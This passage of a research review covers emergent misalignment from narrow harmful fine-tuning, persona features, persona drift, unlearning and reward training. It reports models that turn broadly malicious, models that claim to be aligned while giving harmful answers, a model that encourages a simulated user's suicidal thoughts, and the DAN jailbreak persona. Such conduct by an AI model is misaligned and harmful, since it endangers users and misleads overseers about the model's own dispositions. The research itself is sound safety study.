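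The original control experiment worked much like inoculation. Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Nadaf found only a weak version of this effect in the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first training step on insecure code raised the odds of misaligned answers more than a step on the same code with the educational framing, but only by about 7%. After 375 steps, the models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained with the educational framing. Intent therefore affected the direction of training as the theory predicts, but its effect on behaviour was too small to see at this scale.

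### Why thousands of examples shift a model only partly

Exact updating on 6,000 independent examples would raise the log-odds of "malicious" against "helpful" by more than 23,000 nats, making the malicious character virtually certain. Yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most a fifth of the test questions. Some of this gap may arise because a malicious character could behave well most of the time, either to avoid notice or because a question offers little chance to do harm. But the rate also varies widely between models trained on the same data. Drake and Eberstadt cite misalignment rates of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

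A better explanation is that the list of characters leaves out a narrower one, an assistant that inserts flaws into code of this kind but is otherwise helpful. If this character has a prior of only 0.0001 and a 99% chance of producing each training answer, it overtakes "malicious" after six examples and is about 17,000 times as probable after 20. A perfect Bayesian learner with this character on its list would become broadly malicious for a handful of examples, then recover and keep only the habit of inserting flaws into code.

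The training method partly determines whether a network can represent the narrow hypothesis. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they updated every weight instead, only 0.3% were, and the model still learned to write insecure code. They argue that making the model malicious is a shortcut for a training method with little capacity, and that full fine-tuning has enough capacity not to need it.

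Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment in about 19% of answers. According to Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's fine-tuning service also updates all the weights, and training on insecure code through it produces emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt therefore include a second factor in their explanation, which is how far the training data are from the test questions in the model's internal representation.

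Nadaf's experiments suggest that varied evidence works against the narrow hypothesis. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains caused more broad misalignment than results from concentrated data would predict, even after allowing for the effects of merging separately trained models and of variety itself. Bad advice in four unrelated fields is hard to attribute to a quirk about one of them, so it should strengthen an inference about character. If broad misalignment were only a by-product of large weight changes for one task, dividing the data should have reduced it.

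The update also appears to be local. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used activations recorded before the training to measure how far 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the harmful training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers afterwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This correlation is somewhat inflated because they averaged neighbouring prompts in groups of up to 20 and showed the best layer for each model. The same content caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when they rewrote it in a different format, for example medical advice as code.

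By contrast, when Li and colleagues prompted a model to be evil, distance from the training data had no such effect. Their conclusion that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona is too strong. The result does rule out a single change that makes the Assistant equally malicious everywhere, which is what the formula with one shared p(c) implies. But the probability of each character could depend on the prompt, just as readers expect different people in a medical forum and in a code repository. Evidence from one setting would then transfer best to similar settings. This revised account fits the data, but it predicts less, because someone must first explain which settings the model treats as similar.

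### Persona features inside the network

If fine-tuning selects existing characters, the model should already represent the malicious one before the harmful training begins. Wang and colleagues looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that decomposes a network's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. Among its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that became most active after harmful fine-tuning, then tested each by adding it to the original model's activations.

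Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The team calls the most effective one the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In ordinary documents, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters.

Broad misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in narrow fields. A set of example answers might carry the style of the malicious model that wrote it, but a reward is a single number, so the details of the malicious behaviour must have come from the model being trained. Some of these models also named other characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona and DAN, a character that internet users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules.

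Nadaf tested more directly whether such structures are needed. From an instruction-tuned Qwen model that had no harmful training, he extracted a small subspace of activations that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a cautious one when both say the same words. Removing this subspace throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the subspace carries only the general disposition. The subspace could also have formed during earlier fine-tuning, because the starting model was already an assistant.

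Drake and Eberstadt compared two explanations of the insecure-code result, the selection of a character and a general return to the base model. Fine-tuning moved their models far in the direction associated with losing alignment training, whether or not the data were harmful. Only the misaligned models moved in the malicious direction, which was nearly perpendicular to the first. In these models at least, the selection of a character explains more than a return to the base, though Drake and Eberstadt do not regard the question as settled.

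Their other results show that one direction does not fully explain the misalignment. Removing it from a finished model trained on bad medical advice reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%. But steering a model away from it during full fine-tuning on the same kind of data increased misalignment, from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Training evidently produced the same behaviour through another mechanism.

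### Tracing the features to pretraining text

A feature that exists before harmful training does not necessarily come from pretraining, and its origin is difficult to show. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They fine-tuned four open-weight assistants on subtly harmful advice and found that features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusal and for the assistant's identity became less active. When they strengthened one feature in Gemma 3 27B, 62% of answers were misaligned, compared with 35% after the harmful fine-tuning itself.

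The team then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most. The top documents included stories and fan pages about villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and cynical opinion pieces. The documents came from a comparable public collection because the models' developers have not published their pretraining data. The search shows what kind of text activates the features, but not which text created them.

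To test the connection, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the retrieved documents, presenting each document as the assistant's reply to a suitable prompt. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.58%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They also had another model write new dialogues using the same documents as seeds. Training on those dialogues raised misalignment to as much as 10.42%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Under the same conditions, training on dialogues seeded with random documents gave a rate of 3.96%.

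The failure counts against a simple version of the theory, in which training on any text by or about a villain makes a model more likely to speak as that villain. It counts less against the claim that fine-tuning gives the model evidence about the Assistant in particular. A page from a fan site is a strange reply to a user, and models may learn more from it about the format of replies than about the character of whoever gives them. The high rates of incoherence suggest that the models did learn to write odd replies. Vetter and colleagues propose that the synthetic dialogues attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. Their data cannot yet separate this from an effect of machine-written phrasing, because nobody wrote the same dialogues by hand. Intervening in pretraining would be a better test of where the characters come from, and a few teams have done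 so by adding documents about AI.

### The Assistant Axis

If fine-tuning selected the Assistant's good character from those learned in pretraining, the base model should contain something close to it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters in three assistants, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 replies per role. They then averaged the activations over the replies that were in character to get a vector for each role.

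The main direction of variation was much the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other, with the default Assistant near the professional end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activation and the average over the other roles. When they pushed activations away from the Assistant, the models began to claim human names and birthplaces, and some wrote mystical prose when pushed further.

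The axis exists at least partly before fine-tuning. When the team ran the base version of Gemma on replies written by the tuned version, the main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. This could mean only that both models represent the same differences between texts, not that they contain the same characters. In a second test, the team took the axis from the tuned models and added it to the base versions of Gemma and Llama as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that fine-tuning adds other associations, such as being an AI.

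Fine-tuning holds a model in this position only loosely. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. In coding and writing tasks, the fine-tuned models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, they moved far from it. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

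The team calls this movement persona drift. The model mostly responds to what the user has just written, rather than changing through a slow accumulation over many turns. The user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. The model drifts because the user's messages change too. This is what one would expect if the prompt helps determine which character is speaking.

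Distance from the Assistant is a risk factor for harm but doesn't determine it. After the model had played a role for one turn, its position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value) with how often it answered a harmful question on the next turn. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues kept activations along the axis from falling below a typical value for the Assistant, harmful replies to prompts that impose a malicious persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. The intervention changes which character speaks, so the large effect is good evidence that character matters for safety. The remaining harmful replies must depend on something else, or on aspects of character that the axis doesn't capture.

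### Whether there is a single malicious character

A person's traits tend to go together, so a model that had taken on a malicious character should describe itself as malicious, or at least describe itself consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled.

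Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned system every time, but they also gave harmful answers. Given ten attempts at each of 350 questions, the insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the legal-advice model to 92% and the security-advice model to 97%. When the insecure-code model had to pick out its own earlier answers, it recognised 97% of the harmless ones but only 14% of the most harmful.

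The persona account could explain the second group, since malicious people lie about themselves. But explaining the first group would require a character that admits to being malicious, and the theory doesn't predict which data should produce which character. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found the two in nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. If they are right, fine-tuning can separate traits that usually occur together in people, and the result may resemble no single character from the pretraining text.

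### Selection or damage

If fine-tuning selects one of the characters a model learned in pretraining, the other characters should survive. A model whose default character has become malicious should still be able to play a kindly tour guide when a user asks. Costa and Vicente tested this in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Each model played 100 characters and answered each question in a moral values questionnaire ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers compared the original assistant with one version trained on insecure code and another trained on secure code.

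In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code. The characters also became less consistent. For 109 of the 3,000 pairs of character and question, repeated answers differed by at least four points, compared with two pairs after training on secure code and none in the original model. A loss of general ability does not seem to be the cause, since MMLU scores did not detectably fall for any of the four models, and all three versions of GPT-4o looked up numbers in a table without error. Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning that the mechanism for telling characters apart and keeping them consistent has deteriorated.

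If they are right, harmful fine-tuning partly replaces what the base model learned. But much of the effect is not specific to harmful data. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%, an increase more than half as large as the one from insecure code. Across the four models, consistency fell by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code. The clearest evidence of an effect specific to harmful training comes from a second questionnaire, about personality, on which GPT-4o's share of extreme answers rose from 30% to 60% with insecure code but fell slightly with secure code.

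The sampling settings also make the changes look larger than they are. Costa and Vicente sampled answers at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies all log-odds by ten. Suppose a model assigns probability to only two ratings and gives the extreme one 0.45. At this temperature, it would choose the extreme rating 12% of the time, but if training raised the probability to 0.55, it would do so 88% of the time. A large increase in extreme answers could therefore come from a modest reweighting, and the study would need to report the underlying probabilities to rule this out.

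Selection could produce some of the inconsistency. If the malicious character sometimes answered in place of the tour guide, the same question would get a 5 one time and a 0 another. Costa and Vicente have evidence against the simplest version of this idea. When the original models played openly toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness dropped, but most of the models trained on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly everything. A different malicious character, perhaps one that lies about its values, might still fit these results.

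Their evidence from inside the network is suggestive but limited. In one Qwen model, they recorded the activations for 1,000 characters and estimated how many directions the differences between them occupied. In the final layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than with secure code. Averaged over all layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point. Moving every character equally towards malice could not have caused this drop. But because the loss was mostly in the last layers, it could also mean that the characters remain intact in earlier layers and have become harder to express.

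Selection and damage can happen together, but the evidence for selection is stronger. Features that exist before the harmful training can switch misalignment on and off. Training on a little good data also restores most of the good behaviour, which would be surprising if the harmful training had destroyed the Assistant. Nobody seems to have checked whether this also restores the other characters. Costa and Vicente propose repeating the harmful training while penalising any change in how the model plays its other characters. If the Assistant still became malicious, selection alone would be enough to cause emergent misalignment.

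## Abilities and knowledge that survive a change in behaviour

Costa and Vicente could not tell whether harmful fine-tuning had destroyed a model's other characters or only made them harder to express. The same doubt applies to abilities and knowledge. A fine-tuned model that no longer does something its base model did may have lost the ability or only stopped using it. Similarly, a behaviour the base model never seemed to show may be newly learned, or it may rely on an ability the base model already had.

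### Absent, unused or rare

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of a small province and gets the wrong answer. The network may lack the knowledge. It may store the knowledge without using it, so that the right city can be identified from the activations but this information doesn't affect the answer, as in the rerouting that Li and colleagues describe. Or it may use the knowledge rarely, as a reweighted model might, and name the right city once in 200 attempts. Three tests should give different results in these cases.

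| State of the ability | Sampling many times | Probing internal states | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used rarely | Occasional correct answers | Information is present | Fast improvement |
| Stored but unused | No better than guessing | Information is present | Fast, if training picks up the stored signal |
| Absent | No better than guessing | Information is missing | As slow as in a model that never had it |

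Each test can mislead. An ability that a model uses once in a million attempts will look unused in any practical number of samples, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. In Li and colleagues' small transformers, a network could relearn slowly even when the information was intact, so relearning speed was a poor guide to whether the information had survived.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the identifiers that a medical database assigns to 800 symptoms and signs. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it got 2.8% of the identifiers right. They also drew 50 random samples for each term and called a fact latent if any sample was correct. During fine-tuning on all 800 facts, the model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn a latent fact and 11.4 to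 learn a fact that wasn't latent. Latent facts that the model had answered correctly in at least a tenth of the samples took an average of 1.0 passes.

Facts that are common in medical writing might be both latent and easy to learn, but latent knowledge still more than doubled the rate of learning after the researchers adjusted for this. A correct answer among the 50 samples is also unlikely to be luck, because the database has nearly 19,000 terms and 50 random guesses at an identifier would succeed about 0.3% of the time. Failure to find a fact is weaker evidence, because a fact that the model gives in 1% of its answers would be missing from all 50 samples 61% of the time. Some of the slowly learned facts were probably latent too, but too rare in the model's answers to appear in the samples.

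### Fast suppression and slow decay

An ability can move from one of these states to another as fine-tuning continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked this in small transformers in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They built an artificial grammar with four levels, in which every symbol can expand in six interchangeable ways, like synonyms. They pretrained the models on the whole grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that use only three of the six expansions.

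The fine-tuning text follows the pretraining distribution, except that every sequence containing a deleted synonym is removed. If a model fits this text perfectly, its distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior, with the pretraining distribution as the prior.

The share of deleted synonyms in the models' output fell quickly from half to almost zero. But when a prompt contained a deleted synonym, the models still treated it as equivalent to the ones they used. Their activations hardly differed between the two, and their predictions of what came next stayed close to the best possible. These abilities began to deteriorate only after orders of magnitude more training. Predictions on the fine-tuning text kept improving throughout, so the models came closer to the exact posterior while losing the mechanism behind the behaviour it rules out.

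Luo and colleagues explain why suppression is faster than decay by how the weights move. The fine-tuning text pushes the weights steadily in the direction that suppresses deleted synonyms. Nothing pushes for or against the representation of those synonyms, but random differences between batches slowly wear it away. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the direction is consistent, but only about η√t if the directions are random. Covering a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps for suppression and (d/η)² for decay. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression should take ten times as long and decay a hundred times as long.

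Both relationships held at the three learning rates the team tried. In another run, they changed the training loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already improbable enough. The representations faded at the same pace, so continued suppression of those tokens was not the cause. Weight decay made the representations fade faster, as Li and colleagues also found, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights slowed or prevented the fading.

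The pattern also appeared in a small model that the team pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, and its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after that. When the team added French back to the training data, the model recovered it immediately if the representations were still intact, but much less easily if they had deteriorated. An ability can therefore remain in a model for a while after the model stops using it, and then disappear.

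How long this takes in a large assistant is unknown. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In two code models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the two timescales separated only in some cases.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, such as biological weapons. They can use unlearning, which means training the finished model to do worse on that subject while trying to preserve everything else.

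Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tested how well unlearning survives further fine-tuning, using a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Qwen3-8B originally scored 64.8% on the biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. A standard unlearning method, which trains the model to predict the unwanted material badly, lowered the score to 38.9%. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on a small set of examples from the same subject, it rose to 61.0%, recovering 85% of the loss. Das and Roy's own method changes only the parts of the network that matter most for the knowledge. It lowered the score to 37.8%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 44.5% after 25 steps and 58.4% after 100.

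Probes of the intermediate layers fit this difference. In the original model, a probe reached more than 76% accuracy on the biology material. Accuracy was still about 67% after the standard method, but after the new method it was only about 32% in the layers that method targeted. The knowledge came back faster when a probe could read more of it, as expected if the standard method had left it stored but unused.

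The standard method also cut the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 67.4% to 56.8%. Some of the quick recovery in biology may therefore have come from repairing general damage, which any further training on multiple-choice questions would do. With the new method, the biology score rose by about 20 points in 100 steps although the probe had found little. The probe may have missed stored knowledge, or a few examples may have been enough to rebuild it. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never learned the biology would help separate these explanations.

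### Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

A model cannot store knowledge it never learned from its training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) as evidence that the effect of filtering a subject out of the pretraining data lasts much longer than the effect of unlearning it afterwards. They then ask whether a developer can do better than filtering.

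The researchers pretrained models with up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They used a classifier to rank the documents by medical content and removed the top fifth of the corpus. In some models, they also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining by taking one step, every 50 steps, that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on medical articles and measured how much text it needed to predict such articles as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data.

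| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Relearning speed is a poor measure of stored knowledge here too. The larger filtered model's pretraining left out the fifth of the corpus with the most medical content, yet the model caught up after training on 100,000 tokens, about 0.0005% of the amount used in pretraining. A model trained with suppression needed 20 times as much text as one that had simply not been trained on those documents, so slow learning can come from an obstacle created by training.

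Some of the speed is due to how it was measured, since predicting medical articles depends on their style as well as on medical facts. The suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones on medical knowledge questions after much longer fine-tuning. Suppression had little effect on general text, but it made the larger model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did.

Even the most resistant model caught up on articles after training on text equal to about 0.01% of its pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model trained on filtered data, so their comparison with unlearning doesn't measure how quickly an ordinary model regains what it has unlearned.

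### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that nobody meant to remove, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In an extreme case, Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless instructions, Llama answered general-knowledge questions only slightly better than guessing.

Fine-tuning usually damages some abilities and not others. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small assistant models on seven tasks each, one task at a time, and tested the 14 resulting models on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three percentage points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 changed by less.

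Abro and Tahir then tried to repair the damage without further training. They split the change in each weight matrix into components, kept the largest and discarded the rest. On average, this undid about 81% of the damage and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task, so most of the forgetting wasn't necessary for learning the new task. They attribute this forgetting to random noise that builds up in the weights, which is similar to how Luo and colleagues explain slow decay.

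However, the repair requires the weights from before fine-tuning, so it may have restored abilities that the fine-tuned model had lost. It therefore cannot show whether the abilities had survived unused. A lower benchmark score cannot show this either, because fast suppression would also lower the score.

### Reward training and pass@k

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers poses the opposite problem, because the trained model succeeds where its base usually fails. To find out whether the base model could already solve such problems, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k sampled attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

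1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

A fine-tuned model can therefore score higher than its base at small k and lower at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 80% on one problem but reduces it to zero on the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, but its average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

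Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model's own solutions more frequent, and also narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

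Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would solve about 23% of its problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on seven hard AIME questions it had answered correctly. One case was ambiguous, and they found at least one valid solution for five of the other six. Guessing cannot explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes the tests.

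*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the first part of their conclusion. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, taking the most likely token at each step, got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. With random sampling instead, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, so correct solutions were not rare.

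Under the Bayesian formula, reward training should draw on the base model's solutions, but the formula doesn't predict the narrowing. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the exact posterior multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every training problem, so its pass@k on those problems can't be lower than the base model's. The losses at large k are therefore evidence that training departs from the posterior, although many people cite them to show that it only reweights the base model's solutions. However, the formula doesn't cover new problems, and some of the recipes Yue and colleagues tested, including DAPO, have no penalty for moving away from the base model.

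### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

A more direct approach is to identify which of the trained model's choices the base model needs. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained using only reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, training raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then let the base model write the solutions with occasional help. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If these matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. Otherwise, they used the trained model's top token. The models' top tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and the success rate reached 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain.

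The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. Refusals also depend heavily on their opening words, but here choices later in the response contributed more, adding a further 5.2 percentage points, or 56% of the gain.

Zhang and colleagues could not replace those later choices with something simpler. When they kept the opening but used the base model's most likely token wherever the models disagreed, the success rate was only 14.7%. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions cut the success rate to 4.5%. The base model could use the right token when given it but could not reliably choose it.

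The 4% figure understates the change. The assisted solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model supplied roughly 250 tokens per solution, and it had to read the whole solution to do so. A strong chess player could turn many of a beginner's losses into wins by changing a few moves per game, but knowing which moves to change is most of what the beginner lacks. Similarly, knowing when to check for double counting is a large part of mathematical skill, even if one word is enough to start the check.

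The team also tested whether sharpening the base distribution could reproduce the gain. Their method aims to raise each reply's probability to the fourth power and rescale, which multiplies all log-odds by four. On AIME, it did no better than taking the most likely token at each step and recovered none of the gain overall. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, it recovered 18% to 27% of it across three models.

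This failure isn't evidence against reweighting by reward, because sharpening favours likely replies whether or not they are correct. If a model gave the right answer 10% of the time and a single wrong answer 90% of the time, exact sharpening would cut the right answer's share to about 0.02%, whereas rewarding correct answers would increase it. The method also only approximates the sharpened distribution, and it worked poorly on long solutions. The share of AIME replies with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

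The borrowing experiment also suggests that better accuracy does not have to reduce coverage. With 256 attempts, the assisted base model solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model alone. The assisted model's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model alone could be due to chance.

### Evidence that training adds abilities

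Reward training cannot reinforce a solution that the model never samples. GRPO trains a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same problem, so a problem provides no learning signal if every attempt fails. The best evidence for new abilities comes from methods that overcome this limitation.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit to teach a model to solve puzzles it had previously failed. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. The team then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, and after this warm-up rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then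 improved abruptly until it solved almost all of them.

No teacher supplied solutions, so the result is strong evidence that rewards can produce an ability that sampling would not have found. But the starting model had already been fine-tuned, so the experiment doesn't establish what its pretrained base could do. In related experiments on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

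Even this result is compatible with the Bayesian formula. If one anchored update with reward r₁ is followed by another with reward r₂, which takes the first result as its reference, the final optimum is

π₂(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r₁(x)/β₁ + r₂(x)/β₂).

In practice, the model needs the warm-up to succeed, because partial credit leads it step by step to solutions it would otherwise never have produced. In theory, a single update with the combined reward would be enough, since it would have the same optimum.

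Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on teacher-written solutions to about 20 of those problems, and then applied GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. After the three rounds, the models could solve 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had never solved.

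That count overstates the expansion. The number of unsolved problems fell only from 538 to 350, which means that the trained models failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved. The starting models would also have solved some of the 538 by chance if given another 256 attempts.

The starting scores are suspiciously low as well. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts, a smaller share than random guessing would. Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base on four years of AIME problems. If the test conditions lowered the starting scores, some of the improvement may come from adapting to those conditions. Because a teacher wrote some of the solutions, the gains also don't show how much reward alone can add.

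Longer training may also help. Sun and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' finding that ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning, let models solve more puzzles of kinds the base model did poorly on. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau. But *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tests problems that the base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, and finds that reward training made only a modest number of them solvable. It suggests that the reason may be how models explore during training, rather than an inability to learn the solutions.

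### What "already there" can mean

Whether reward training adds abilities depends partly on what counts as already having one. A nonzero probability under the base model is a weak criterion, because a language model gives every text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would spell out a correct solution. For a particular solution of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance that random tokens match it is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ per attempt. Raising that chance to one half takes an increase of about 1,151 nats in log-odds, which the formula would give for a reward advantage of only 1.15 when β = 0.001. By this criterion, fine-tuning could never add an ability, because even a random number generator already has every ability.

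A useful claim about a model's ability has to state how many attempts the model gets. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a researcher measuring pass@1024 would probably say the model has the ability. In a training run that samples 16 attempts per problem, only 1.6% of the groups for this problem would contain a success. A user who asks once would reasonably say the model can't solve it.

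In long tasks, making existing behaviour more frequent can amount to a new ability. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99% is a modest reweighting, an increase of 2.4 in log-odds, but the model then completes the task 37% of the time.

This is one reason why results on small models do not set a limit on what the strongest models of 2026 gained from reward training. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on single questions. They limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggest that larger-scale training, or training on multi-step interaction with an environment, might produce new reasoning. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models for this kind of multi-step work,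 but none of the studies described here compares a 2026 frontier model with its own base.

Model size also affects what fine-tuning can find. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and counted how often a change improved performance on a task. Almost no changes helped in small models, but the share that helped grew steadily with size. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, picking the 50 best random changes and having the resulting models vote on answers often matched reinforcement learning, though part of the improvement was better formatting. Larger models may therefore have more abilities that small changes to their pretrained weights can bring out, which would make reward training look more like elicitation as models grow. But the experiment tested only weights close to the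 pretrained ones, so it cannot show how much more a long training run could add by moving further away.

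## Experiments that change the pretraining data and keep the fine-tuning fixed

To test whether pretraining affects an assistant's behaviour, researchers can pretrain several models on different data, give them all the same fine-tuning, and check whether they still differ. If they do, the difference must come from pretraining or from chance. This is a cleaner test than comparing an assistant with its base model, which can't show whether fine-tuning left a shared behaviour alone or taught it again.

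These experiments change the prior and hold the later evidence fixed. The Bayesian account predicts that fine-tuning will add the same amount, (r(a) − r(b))/β, to every model's log-odds between replies a and b, so the gap between the base models' log-odds should not change. If one base model favours reply a at odds of 8 to 1 and another at 2 to 1, the first model's odds should still be four times the second's after fine-tuning.

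### Documents about AI systems

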